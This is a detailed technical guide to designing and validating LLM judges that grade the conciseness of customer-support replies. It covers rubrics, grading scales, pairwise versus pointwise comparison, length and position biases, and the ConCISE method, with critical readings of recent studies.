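| 0 | Succinct | As concise as it can be, with nothing beyond what the prompt requested |
| 1 | Pretty short | On the short side, but some words or details could still go |
| 2 | Average length | Long enough for a full response; neither wordy nor concise |
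| 3 | Moderately long | On the long side, but not yet fully detailed or rambling |
| 4 | Verbose | Particularly long or wordy, with extra details, given the request |

The scale explicitly separates verbosity from correctness, so a wrong answer can still count as succinct. It is less useful for finding padding because the description of 4 covers length due to either repetition or "rich and insightful detail", so a rambling reply and a thorough one can get the same score. The levels also use different criteria. A grader chooses between 0 and 1 by considering what could be cut, but between 2 and 3 mostly by judging length.

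A scale for the shop could use a single idea throughout, namely how much of the reply the customer doesn't need:

| Score | Description | Example from the headphones replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unneeded | "Yes, you can return them within 30 days, in their original box." |
| 1 | A few unneeded words, but no whole sentence | The same reply with "of course, absolutely" after "Yes" |
| 2 | One unneeded sentence | The reply with the refund details, for the customer who didn't ask |
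| 3 | Two unneeded sentences | "Great question! We're happy to help. Yes, you can, within 30 days." |
| 4 | Three or more | The 47-word reply with the thanks and good wishes |

The reply that scores 3 also leaves out the box, but that omission belongs under the completeness criterion. The rubric should include an instruction to count each unneeded sentence separately, even when commas join them.

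Some evidence suggests that such descriptions help. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that a judge needed both reference answers and score descriptions to agree well with people. It tested only two models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, both now old, and covered general response quality rather than conciseness. Anchors also take work to write and check. If the shop only wants to know whether a reply is good enough to send, a pass-or-fail judgment is simpler.

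### Writing rules for borderline cases

The notes from the first batch show where rules are needed. In *MetricMate*, Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues asked six people, most of them software engineers, to write criteria for a chatbot that records hospital patients' details. The participants could easily spot a bad output but struggled to explain what was wrong with it. Comparing two similar replies with different grades may help, because the grader only has to name the difference.

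A useful rule names something a grader can see in the reply and gives a verdict. "Use common sense about apologies" does neither. After a first batch, the shop's rules might be:

- One short apology is fine if the shop caused the problem. Any other apology is unneeded.
- Text that the law requires never counts as unneeded.
- A warning is fine if a customer who didn't know about it could lose money or miss a deadline.
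- Information about a later step, such as the refund, is unneeded unless the customer asked about it or must do something to get it.

Under the last rule, the refund sentence in the example at the start of this section fails because the customer asked only about returning an item. Another shop might reasonably decide otherwise. The rules are meant to make graders decide the same way each time, and each rule should come with one example that passes and one that fails. The list should be short, since a person grading a hundred replies won't remember thirty rules.

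### Would two experts agree?

Anthropic considers a task clear enough if two experts in the field, working independently, would reach the same pass or fail verdict. It applies this to a judge's criteria too, warning that vague rubrics lead to inconsistent grades. The shop could have two experienced members of its support team grade the same 40 replies separately, using the frozen wording, and then discuss every reply on which they differ.

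Graders often disagree because the wording is unclear. One may have taken "the customer" to mean the person who wrote the email, and the other any typical customer. Rewriting the sentence to specify which customer is meant fixes the problem.

But two informed people can understand a criterion the same way and still want different things. In the *MetricMate* study, one participant wanted the hospital chatbot to skip remarks such as "I am sorry you are not feeling well" and get to the point, while two others valued these remarks as a sign of empathy. Anthropic also accepts that experts may disagree about whether a research report is comprehensive.

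Professions may also differ in what they count as concise. In *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, 18 physicians and 12 psychologists rated AI-written notes. The psychologists gave them 3.7 out of 5 for being succinct, and the physicians gave them 4.7, though both groups averaged 4.3 across all eight qualities. But the groups were small, and the psychologists' notes may have been wordier if the two professions were rating notes from different kinds of appointment.

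In such cases, a rule can make people give the same verdict without changing what they think. If the hospital bans expressions of sympathy, all three participants can apply the ban and would pass Anthropic's test. The judge would then measure whether the chatbot follows a ban that two of them consider a mistake. Such a rule is acceptable when someone has the authority to set it, as the shop's owner does for the shop's emails. The developer should then record in the criterion who set the rule, so that nobody later mistakes the grades for a general measure of conciseness. Where nobody has that authority, the developer should treat the disagreement as a finding and keep it in the labels instead of writing a rule to remove it.

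## Putting the question to the judge

After fixing the wording of the criterion, the developer puts it into a prompt and decides what material the judge receives, whether it grades one reply or compares two, which scale it uses, how many qualities it grades at once, whether it gets examples, and whether it may answer "unknown".

### What the judge sees

The conciseness prompt in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* gives the judge only the response. From that alone, the judge can spot repetition and filler, but it can only guess whether a customer needs the refund details in the shop's 24-word reply.

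The prompt was adequate for its original purpose. The researchers wanted to explain why judges' grades differ from people's, and conciseness was one of 47 properties of the responses that they considered. A developer who wants to grade conciseness itself should add the user's request to the prompt. For the shop, this is the customer's email, any earlier messages and the rule on returns. A judge that isn't given the rule might well treat "in their original box" as padding.

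A developer can also give the judge a reference answer. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) had judges score answers one at a time from 1 to 5 and checked whether the answer people preferred got the higher score. A reference answer raised the average accuracy of 11 open models from 67.8% to 73.6%, but the average for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 rose only from 80.0% to 81.7%. The test measured general quality. If the judge is scoring conciseness, a reference answer might lead it to penalize any reply longer than the reference. The shop's list of needed facts provides much the same information without suggesting a length.

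### One reply or two

*PersEvalBench* (2026) compares pointwise and pairwise grading on a different quality, whether a reply uses the user's personal history appropriately. Each of its 403 pairs contains a good reply and a flawed one. When five judges scored each reply on its own from 1 to 5, they gave the good one the higher score in 63.0% of pairs. When they saw both replies at once, they picked the good one 89.0% of the time.

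This makes pointwise grading look worse than it was. The judges that scored replies separately gave both the same score in 35.9% of pairs, so they scored the flawed reply higher in only about 1%. If a coin toss broke the ties, pointwise grading would be right in 81% of pairs on average.

*SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, describes a similar result for people. Attorneys put answers of known quality in almost perfect order when they compared them in pairs, but their rubric scores barely reflected that order. A GPT-5.4 grader also came closer to the attorneys' ordering when it compared answers in pairs. According to the review, however, a preference alone gives no reasons and only ranks an answer against others, so it isn't a grade that still holds when those others change.

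If the shop's judge compares the 47-word reply about the headphones with an even wordier one, it should pick the 47-word reply, even though 35 of those words are padding. Pairwise grading is therefore a good way to choose between two versions of the model's instructions, but it can't establish that a reply is good enough to send. The developer also has to run each comparison twice, because the order of the replies can affect which one the judge picks, as the next section explains.

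The two forms of grading can also conflict. In a case from *FairJudge* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 gave two shortened texts different scores when it graded them separately, but called them a tie when it compared them, because their word counts had fallen by similar amounts. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but a developer who switches from one form to the other should validate the judge again.

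### The scale

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models rate 150 items on three scales. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores match exactly and falls if one set is consistently higher. Agreement between the students' average and the models' average was 0.853 when they rated the items from 0 to 5, 0.805 from 0 to 10, and 0.840 from 0 to 100.

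The paper's title recommends the scale from 0 to 5, but the differences between scales are small. The scale from 0 to 10 did best on a set of open-ended questions, though that result comes from only 25 items. All raters could give fractional scores, so a rating from 0 to 5 could take far more than six values.

The same judge often rated the same text inconsistently when the scale changed. Agreement between a judge's scores on the three scales averaged 0.95 for toxicity, but only 0.74 for the open-ended questions. A shop that sends replies scoring at least 4 out of 5 therefore can't switch to 8 out of 10 and expect the same replies to pass.

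Vaugrante and Hagendorff varied the scale, the prompt and the model together. Ten recent models rated the sentiment of 501 sentences and the toxicity of 521, using three levels of prompt detail and four scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1, and 0 to 100). That made 120 set-ups for each quality. The researchers converted all the ratings to the 1 to 7 scale and compared them with the average rating from 10 people for sentiment or 15 for toxicity. On average, the set-ups' mean ratings differed from people's by only 0.11 points.

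But changing only the scale could shift a set-up's average rating by as much as 0.93 points, or about 15% of the range. The scale from −3 to 3 caused most of this, because judges using it rated sentences as too toxic. The researchers suggest that the judges took 0 to mean "neutral" instead of the midpoint between harmless and very toxic. Among the other scales, the choice of scale changed toxicity ratings by an average of 0.07 points.

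If this explanation is right, the meaning of each number matters more than how many numbers there are. The conciseness scale in *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) runs from 1 to 10 but has only four descriptions. A response in which every sentence contributes something can get 8, 9 or 10, and the judge has no guidance for choosing among them. The shop's scale from 0 to 4 has a description for every number.

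Even so, judges often miss the exact level that people choose. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested three of the cheaper current models on several sets of human ratings. On HelpSteer2, which covers general qualities of assistants' replies, including verbosity, the judges matched people's level between 39% and 55% of the time. A rule that assigned fixed grades without reading the replies matched it 60% of the time. These figures combine all the qualities, so the result for verbosity could be better or worse, but they are still a good reason to consider a simple pass or fail.

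### One quality per call or several

Anthropic advises using a separate judge for each quality, partly to guard against the halo effect, in which a grader's opinion of one quality affects the grades for others. For example, a judge might rate a wordy reply as concise because the reply is friendly.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, found that the judges' grades for different qualities move together, but no more than people's grades do. On one set of essays, the median measure of how closely the grades move together, after a statistical adjustment, was 0.19 for the judges, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for two human raters. On another set, the figures were 0.37 for the judges and 0.53 and 0.59 for the people.

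Rao and Callison-Burch had their judges grade one criterion per call, and then all the criteria in a single call with a separate verdict on each. They were mainly comparing the judges with cheaper classifiers, and their conclusions were the same either way. Using a single call cost about 45% less for the OpenAI and Google models and 18% less for DeepSeek's. The shop has only two criteria, conciseness and completeness, so it would save little. A developer with 20 criteria could try both methods on the same replies and see whether the grades differ.

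A single verdict on several qualities is a poor measure of any one of them. One of the pairwise prompts in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* has the judge consider whether the answers are "helpful, relevant, and concise", then whether they are creative, and then whether they omit anything important. The judge returns one overall verdict, so a win for the shorter answer may have nothing to do with conciseness.

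### Examples and detailed instructions

Examples should help a judge apply a criterion as its author intended, but the evidence for this is mixed. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's shortest prompt contained little more than the task and the scale. A longer one added three examples and fuller instructions. The longest added more examples, a description of the scale's values and a procedure for reasoning step by step. The longer prompts made almost no difference to sentiment ratings. For toxicity, agreement with people rose from 0.910 to 0.941, where 1 is perfect agreement. The examples may have contributed to this increase, but the researchers also changed other parts of the prompts.

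In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, adding examples to the judge's prompt worked poorly compared with correcting its grades statistically. That test used older models and concerned overall quality.

Longer prompts can also change the kind of mistakes a judge makes. In their test with 600 factual questions, Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured leniency, the share of a judge's errors in which it passes a wrong answer. Leniency was 81.3% with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest, though accuracy hardly changed.

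The shop should choose its examples so that length doesn't give away the grade. If all the passing replies were short and all the failing ones long, a judge could match every grade by looking only at length. The failing examples could include the 12-word reply that opens with "Great question! We're happy to help." and the passing ones could include a long set of instructions for returning a parcel from abroad, in which the customer needs every step. The examples should come from the first batch of replies, because validation can't test the judge on replies whose correct grades it has already been given.

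### Permission to answer "unknown"

Anthropic recommends the "Unknown" option to discourage judges from making things up. The shop's judge might need it if a customer writes "Same question as last time" and the earlier email is missing. The judge shouldn't use it for borderline replies, since the rubric has rules for those.

The developer should count the unknowns separately and have a person grade those replies. Rao and Callison-Burch let their judges answer that they couldn't assess a criterion, and left those cases out when they calculated accuracy. This is reasonable, but a judge could then look very accurate by skipping every difficult reply. A developer who does the same should report how many replies the judge skipped. If the number is large, the prompt is probably missing something the judge needs.

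With all these choices made, the shop's prompt might begin like this:

> You will see a customer's email, our returns policy and a reply. Grade only how much of the reply this customer doesn't need. Ignore anything that is missing, because a separate check covers that. First list the words or sentences the customer doesn't need. Then give a grade from 0 to 4, using the scale below. If you can't tell what the customer asked, answer "Unknown".

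The scale, the rules for borderline cases and the examples would follow. When a grade looks wrong, a person can check the list of unneeded words.

### The choice of model

In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiments, the choice of model usually mattered more than the wording of the prompt. Switching models changed leniency, the share of a judge's errors that pass a wrong answer rather than fail a right one, by as much as 56.1 percentage points. The average judge made about 21 errors on the 600 questions, so a shift that large would change about 12 of them from failing a right answer to passing a wrong one, or the reverse. It would matter more for a judge that made many errors, as a judge of conciseness may well do. A lenient judge would pass padded replies, while a strict one would lead the developer to cut replies that were fine.

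No model was best throughout. GLM-5.3 ranked first of the ten in four of the toxicity set-ups and ninth in two others. Averaging three models' ratings reduced the deviation from people's ratings by more than a third, so using several judges may be safer than looking for the best one. The researchers tried asking the models to reason less only on the factual questions, where it affected neither accuracy nor leniency.

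The study tested sentiment, toxicity and factual accuracy, so its small average error may not apply to conciseness. The people in the study agreed less about toxicity than about sentiment, and the design of the judge mattered more for toxicity. Conciseness is probably more like toxicity, because two people can easily disagree about whether a customer needs to know about her refund.

### Asking for a shorter version

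*ConCISE*, published in November 2025 by researchers at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, replaces the request for a grade with a request for shorter versions of the answer. If an answer is concise when no word can go without harm, then the amount a model can remove should indicate how wordy the answer was. The method works like this:

1. A model receives the question and the answer and writes three shorter versions. One is a summary in new words, one is a summary made of sentences copied from the answer, and one is a pruned copy without the non-essential words.
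2. A model checks whether each version keeps the meaning and all the names, dates and places.
3. A program divides the length of each version by the length of the original answer and averages the three ratios.

Suppose the answer has 100 words, the two summaries have 60 and 50, and the pruned copy has 70. The score is

(60/100 + 50/100 + 70/100) / 3 = 0.60

A higher score means a more concise answer. If the model couldn't shorten the answer at all, the score would be 1.

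The paper defines the symbol for each shorter version as the difference in length between that version and the original, which doesn't match its formula. In the example, the differences are 40, 50 and 30 words, which would give a score of 0.40. The score would then rise as the model removed more words, so wordier answers would look more concise. The formula makes sense only if the symbols stand for the lengths of the shorter versions, and the positive correlations with people's ratings suggest that the researchers calculated it that way.

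The second step is also unclear. The check is supposed to catch summaries that are short because they leave out something the reader needs. But the formula doesn't use its results, and the paper doesn't explain what happens to a version that fails.

To test ConCISE, the researchers took answers to questions based on 50 Wikipedia pages and had GPT-4o write a wordier version of each by adding repetition and filler but no new facts. Three people rated the answers for conciseness from 1 to 5 and compared them in pairs. The researchers tried ConCISE with four models and compared it with two ordinary judges, one that scored each answer's conciseness from 0 to 10 and one that chose the more concise of two answers.

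| Method | Spearman correlation with people's ratings | Agreement with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| ConCISE with GPT-4o | 0.63 | 90% |
| ConCISE with Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.54 | 94% |
| ConCISE with Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.52 | 94% |
| ConCISE with Mistral Large 2 | 0.47 | 94% |
| Asking for a score | −0.11 | n/a |
| Asking for a choice | n/a | 39% |

The Spearman correlation is a common form of rank correlation.

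The test was probably too easy for this result to count as a decisive win for ConCISE. GPT-4o was instructed to make each rewritten answer "notably longer" without adding facts. If each pair consisted of an original and its padded version, as seems likely, a program that always chose the shorter answer would have been right almost every time and might have beaten 94%. The paper doesn't report how well a word count did, so there is no evidence that three rewrites by a language model do better than counting words.

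The sample is also small. The paper doesn't state how many answers people rated, but its significance tests imply between 40 and 50. With so few, a measured correlation of 0.63 is consistent with a true value from about 0.4 to 0.8, and the order of the four models could easily be due to chance.

The poor results of the ordinary judges are suspicious too. Choosing at random between two answers would be right half the time, but one of these judges was right only 39% of the time, even when one answer was probably full of deliberate repetition. A strong preference for longer text or a fault in the set-up could explain this. The judge that gave scores was at a disadvantage because it saw only the answer, while the people also saw the question. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a judge can notice repetition without seeing the question. The researchers limit their conclusion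 to this dataset and these prompts.

A harder test would include pairs where the longer answer is more concise for its reader. The shop could compare the 24-word reply about the refund with the 12-word reply that opens with "Great question!", both as answers to the customer who asked about returns and refunds. Choosing by word count would wrongly favor the shorter reply. ConCISE might choose correctly because its prompt includes the question.

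The pruned copy could be useful even if the scores based on it turn out to be no better than a word count. If a model shortens "Yes, you can return them within 30 days, in their original box" to "Yes, within 30 days, in original box", the developer can see that it cut only words that made the reply grammatical. The pruned copy has 7 of the original 12 words, a ratio of 0.58, even though nothing was wrong with the reply, so 1 shouldn't be treated as the target.

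### Does the judge apply the criterion?

A judge might read a careful definition of conciseness and then grade the reply on whether it seems well written. Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, investigated this by giving judges increasingly detailed instructions. The first prompt asked only for the quality of a text from 1 to 5. The second added the name of a criterion, such as "Logicality". The third added a definition and a description of every score. The researchers used eight datasets with human ratings on 34 criteria. These are some of the average correlations with people's ratings:

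| Judge | Quality only | Name of criterion | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |

For GPT-4 Turbo, naming the criterion helped a little and defining it made practically no difference. The full rubric made Phi-3 worse.

The researchers also tried a method that gives the model no instructions. They calculated each text's perplexity, a number that is low when a model could easily have predicted the words. For criteria about writing quality, perplexity correlated better with people's ratings than prompted judges did, with an average correlation of 0.51 against 0.44.

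One explanation is that the rubric had little effect and the judges mostly scored general text quality. Another is that the models had already learned what words like "fluency" mean, so a definition added nothing. People's ratings of different qualities may also overlap, because a fluent story tends to be coherent, and then a judge that scored only general quality would match people's ratings reasonably well on both. The correlations can't separate these explanations. The models tested are from 2024, and current ones may follow a rubric more closely.

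Rubrics helped most with unusual criteria, such as whether a story was surprising. This is mildly encouraging for the shop, because its definition of conciseness depends on its own returns policy and view of apologies. But a general sense of good text could badly mislead a judge about conciseness, since a full, polished reply may contain a lot that the customer doesn't need.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* includes an example of a judge that didn't follow its rubric. The rubric's default score for verbosity was 2, unless there was clear evidence of padding. The judge gave a 4, the worst score, to a long but useful explanation, and a 1 to a short answer that should have got a 2. Both errors would be expected if the judge was scoring length.

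The shop can test its judge by changing the criterion and keeping the replies the same. It could add a rule that friendly greetings count as necessary, then have the judge grade the headphones replies again. The reply that opens with "Great question! We're happy to help" should get a better grade, while the grade for the 24-word reply about the refund should stay the same. If the grades hardly change, the judge is probably not applying the criterion, and rewording the criterion won't help.

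## Testing whether the judge rewards length

Suppose the shop tests two sets of instructions for its model. One produces 40-word replies that answer the customer's question. The other produces 80-word replies with the same facts and many pleasantries. A judge that rewards length may give the longer replies better grades for conciseness, and the developer will adopt the instructions that produce padded replies. If the developer uses the same judge to choose the next change, the replies can keep getting longer while their grades keep improving.

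A preference for length is especially harmful in a judge of conciseness because it raises the grades of the wordy replies the judge is meant to catch. It harms other judges too, but a judge of accuracy can prefer longer replies and still catch most false statements.

### Tests that need no human labels

A developer can test whether the judge rewards length before asking anyone to grade replies. To do this, the developer edits a reply in a way that should change the grade by a known amount, or not at all. For example, the customer who asked whether she could return her opened headphones got this reply: "Yes, you can return them within 30 days, in their original box. We hope this answers your question." It gets a 2 on the shop's scale from 0 to 4, where 0 is best, because it has one unneeded sentence.

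| Test | A sound judge of conciseness | Signs of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Add filler: "Thank you for getting in touch." | The grade worsens from 2 to 3 | The grade stays the same or improves |
| Remove needed content: "in their original box" | The grade stays at 2 | An improvement suggests that the judge is counting words; a worse grade suggests that it rewards length or penalises omissions |
| Swap the order of two replies in a comparison | The same reply wins | The winner depends on its position |
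| Repeat the call | The grade stays the same | The grade changes |

The filler test isn't enough, because a judge that only counted words would pass it. Removing the box would reveal such a judge, because it would give the shorter reply a better grade. The conciseness grade should stay the same, since the reply contains as much unneeded text as before. The shorter reply is worse for the customer, but the completeness check covers the omission. It helps to start with a reply graded in the middle of the scale, because one that already has the best grade can't improve.

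The developer can also lengthen a reply by adding information the customer needs. Adding the sentence about the refund shouldn't worsen the grade of the reply to the customer who asked how and when she would get her money back.

Repeating the call is a test in itself and also helps interpret the other tests, because many judges change some verdicts when they get the same prompt twice. To correct for this, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, send each original prompt twice and subtract the share of verdicts that change on repetition from the share that change after an edit. If a judge changes 26 of 100 verdicts after the edit and 10 of 100 on repetition, the excess is 16.

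The excess slightly understates the effect of the edit, because chance sometimes reverses a change that the edit caused. If the two act independently, the edit in this example changes 20 verdicts. Chance reverses 2 of those and changes 8 of the other 80, leaving 18 + 8 = 26 changed verdicts. The researchers call a result a bias only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is above 5 in 100. A shop could use the same threshold.

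The edits also need checking. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, had a model expand 50 short answers, but 16 came out shorter than the originals. A word count will find that mistake, but only reading the text will show whether a model that was asked for filler added a useful fact.

### How judges react to padding

Soumik used these 50 pairs to test five judges. The original answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. The expansions were meant to elaborate without adding new facts, so the expected verdict was a tie. Each judge's score was the share of pairs in which it chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. With no ties, a score of +0.44 would mean the longer answer won 72% of the time.

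Another 25 pairs tested the opposite case, in which the longer answer was more complete. Each pair contained a thorough answer and a copy cut to about 40% of its length. The thorough answers averaged 485 words.

| Judge | Padding, basic prompt | Padding, step-by-step prompt | Padding, combined prompt | Chose the complete answer (basic prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
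| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

A judge that always chose the longer answer would score 100% in the last column, so Llama's 88% is no evidence against a length preference. The scores for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o are more convincing, because with the basic prompt these judges chose the complete answer without favouring the padded one. With 50 pairs, chance could easily produce Claude's score of −0.12, although Soumik describes Claude as preferring concise answers.

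GPT-4o's score depended heavily on the prompt, rising from −0.04 to +0.26 when Soumik asked it to reason step by step before giving a verdict. The combined prompt added a rubric whose five criteria included completeness and depth of reasoning, which may well favour longer answers, but the step-by-step prompt had no such rubric. The shop's prompt also asks the judge to list unneeded words before grading. Making that list may keep the judge's attention on padding, but the developer should test the final prompt and retest it after any change.

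Lukassen and colleagues found almost the reverse with newer models. They used 500 mathematics and science questions from CALM, a benchmark of judges' biases. Each question had two correct answers, one clearer than the other. GPT-4 Turbo padded one answer with redundant phrases, such as "interestingly enough". The researchers instructed the judges to choose the better answer on six factors, including helpfulness and level of detail, and to ignore length. The table gives the change in how often each judge chose the padded answer, in percentage points.

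| Judge | Clearer answer padded | Less clear answer padded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +9 | +13 |
| GPT-4o | −4 | +2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −10 | −1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −11 | −2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −12 | −1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −18 | −1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −19 | −4 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo chose either answer more often when it was padded. All five models from 2026 chose padded answers less often, but this is visible only when the clearer answer is padded. Before padding, they chose the clearer answer 94% to 98% of the time, so padding the other answer could hardly make them choose it less. A benchmark that pads only the worse answer would therefore wrongly suggest that length doesn't affect these models' choices.

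Lukassen and colleagues count this as a bias because the judges were told to ignore length. It is the right reaction for a judge of conciseness, but it doesn't prove that the same models would grade conciseness well. GPT-6.1 Sol still chose the padded answer in roughly three-quarters of cases, which may be fair when the other answer is less clear. The padding may also have made the answers harder to follow, so the judges could have been responding to clarity rather than length.

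The researchers also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. These models cost far less than ordinary judges. When the clearer answer was padded, only three of the eight changed enough verdicts to count as biased. One of the other five, Clef Flash, slightly favoured whichever answer was padded. A developer who switches to a typed decision model should repeat the tests.

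### Ordinary answers of different lengths

Padding tests use pairs that researchers have constructed. Another approach is to take ordinary answers and check whether the longer ones win more often.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges for length preference using the answers in MT-Bench, a set of two-part questions that Zheng and colleagues created. They calculated the correlation between the difference in the answers' length and the judge's verdict, where 0 means no relationship. The highest value was 0.0103, for GPT-4o-mini. They conclude that developers no longer need to give length preference much attention under standard pairwise rubrics, but warn that they tried only one rubric and one measure.

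This conclusion is too doubtful to rely on when grading conciseness. Longer answers often contain more useful information, so even a sound judge of general quality would probably choose them somewhat more often. The correlations are also suspiciously small. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone typically moves a correlation about 0.02 from its true value, yet all 21 were within 0.011 of zero. The judges read the same answers, so their results aren't independent, but some would still normally be further from zero.

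One possible explanation is the way the calculation handled swapped pairs. The researchers showed each pair in both orders. Suppose answer A has 120 words and answer B has 80. The length difference, first minus second, is +40 when A comes first and −40 when B does. A judge that always prefers the longer answer picks A both times. If a program records these verdicts by position, both support a link with length. But programs often convert the swapped verdict back to the original labels, so that both count as wins for A. If the program doesn't also convert the length difference, one win is paired with +40 and the other with −40, and they cancel out.

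This error would produce a correlation near zero however strongly the judge favoured length. The paper's appendix describes the measure only as a standard Pearson correlation, with no details of how the researchers coded verdicts, ties or the two orders. The error may not have happened, but until the coding is known, the near-zero values are only weak evidence that the judge doesn't favour length.

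*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that the longer of two summaries won about 74% of decided pairs. The correlation between length and verdict was about 0.25. Four models summarised 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, with a target of a tenth of each article's length, and four judges compared the summaries.

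The researchers then made the summaries more equal in length. A program counted the words in each draft, and if the count was more than 10% off the target, it sent the model the difference and a request for a revision. With the revised summaries, the longer one won about 57% of decided pairs, and the correlation fell to 0.16. The average difference in length between winner and loser fell from 13 or 14 words to about one.

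The fall from 74% to 57% probably reflects differences in content as well as the judge's preference for length. Most of the drafts that missed the target length were too short. Half of the first drafts by one model, GLM-4.5-Air, had less than about a quarter of the requested words, so they must have left out a good deal. The revision prompt allowed the model to add "more important details", so the revision changed both the length and the content. Some of the original wins for longer summaries were therefore probably deserved.

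### Why the results disagree

The studies tested different kinds of extra text. In Zarei and colleagues' first drafts, a longer summary usually had room for more of the article. Lukassen and colleagues added phrases that repeated what the answer had already said. Soumik's expansions, from 64 words to 178, fall in between because they may make an explanation easier to follow even without new facts. A judge that rewards information and penalises repetition could favour the longer text in Zarei's study and reject it in Lukassen's without being inconsistent.

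The models also differ in age, with Soumik's judges dating from 2024 and 2025 and the five that penalized padding from 2026. GPT-4o, which both studies tested, was close to neutral in both (with Soumik's basic prompt), so the methods seem to agree where they can be compared. Newer models may be better at detecting padding. But Lukassen told the judges to ignore length, while Soumik asked for little more than a verdict with reasons in the basic prompt, so the prompts may explain some of the improvement.

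The four studies asked judges which answer or summary was better overall, not how concise each one was. Extra detail can properly count in a text's favour on that question, so a shop can't use these results to estimate its own judge's length preference. It can still use the studies' designs to test its judge, and fifty padded replies with fifty repeated calls cost very little.

### Correcting for length afterwards

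If a judge favours length, a developer might leave its verdicts alone and correct the totals. The best-known example is a 2024 version of AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model and reports how often the model wins. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues described the correction in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. They fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the chance of a win from several terms added together:

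log-odds of a win = *quality* + *φ* × *L* + *question*

The quality term is the difference in quality between the two models, and the question term allows for some questions being harder for one model than the other. *L* is the difference in length, squeezed between −1 and 1 so that very long answers don't dominate, and *φ* measures how much length affected the verdicts. Setting *L* to 0 and recalculating the chance of a win gives the corrected win rate, as if the answers had been equally long.

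Suppose the shop compares new instructions with old ones. (The numbers are invented, and the question term is 0.) The new replies are longer, with *L* = 0.8, and the regression gives a quality term of 0.1 and a *φ* of 0.5. The log-odds are 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, which is a win rate of 62%. With *L* at 0, the log-odds fall to 0.1 and the win rate to 52%, so most of the apparent advantage came from length.

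This correction is fair if the extra words were padding. But suppose the new replies are longer because they mention the original box, which the old ones left out. The new replies would be more useful to customers, and a good judge would prefer them for that reason. If the longer reply is nearly always the one that mentions the box, the regression can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the information, and setting *L* to 0 removes both. Separating them requires pairs in which length and content vary independently, such as a short reply that mentions the box and a long one that doesn't.

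Correcting grades of conciseness for length is a bad idea even when the judge is sound. A padded reply is longer than it should be, so a sound judge will give longer replies worse grades on average. Removing every link between grade and length would remove part of what the shop wants to measure. Equalising the lengths beforehand, as Zarei and colleagues did, has the same drawback. It suits a comparison of accuracy or style, but a developer who trims every reply to 30 words can no longer tell which instructions produce padding.

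### The order of the replies

A developer who uses a judge to compare two replies also needs to know whether their order affects the verdict. Zarei and colleagues showed each pair of length-matched summaries in both orders and made the judge choose one each time. The judge picked the same position both times, and therefore a different summary, in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and prompt layout.

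In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders for 52% of pairs and the second summary in both orders for 1%. When the article came after the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the second summary in both orders for 26% of pairs and the first for 7%. Moving the customer's email from the top of the prompt to the bottom could therefore change which replies win.

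Other studies found smaller effects. In Lukassen and colleagues' test, swapping the answers changed 37 of 100 verdicts beyond chance for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, but no more than 6 for any of the models from 2026. Soumik's five judges showed almost no preference for either position when the answers were identical and the judges could call a tie. Zarei's judges were older or smaller models that compared very similar summaries and couldn't call a tie. Zarei's results are still relevant to the shop, even if it uses a newer judge, because it will often compare two drafts of the same email, which are likely to be similar too.

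Repeating the call doesn't reveal this fault. Qwen 3 8B, one of the judges Norman and colleagues tested, was almost perfectly consistent when they repeated the same comparison, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1. But when they swapped the order of the answers, it changed 19% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 37% on a harder benchmark.

Allowing the judge to answer "Equal" did not, on its own, reliably reduce disagreement between its answers in the two orders. When Zarei and colleagues added this option to the question about overall preference, disagreement rose in six of the eight settings. This is partly because a judge could now prefer a summary in one order and call the pair equal in the other, which also counts as disagreement. But that explains little of the increase for DeepSeek-V3.1. With the article first, its disagreement rose from 53% to 70%, even though it answered "Equal" for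 only one of 1,200 pairs.

A more elaborate procedure did better. It works like this:

1. The judge reads each summary separately and writes a short analysis of its informativeness, consistency with the article, coherence and fluency, without naming a winner.
2. The judge then sees both summaries with their analyses and chooses the better one on each quality, or calls them equal.
3. The developer repeats the comparison in the other order, using the same analyses.

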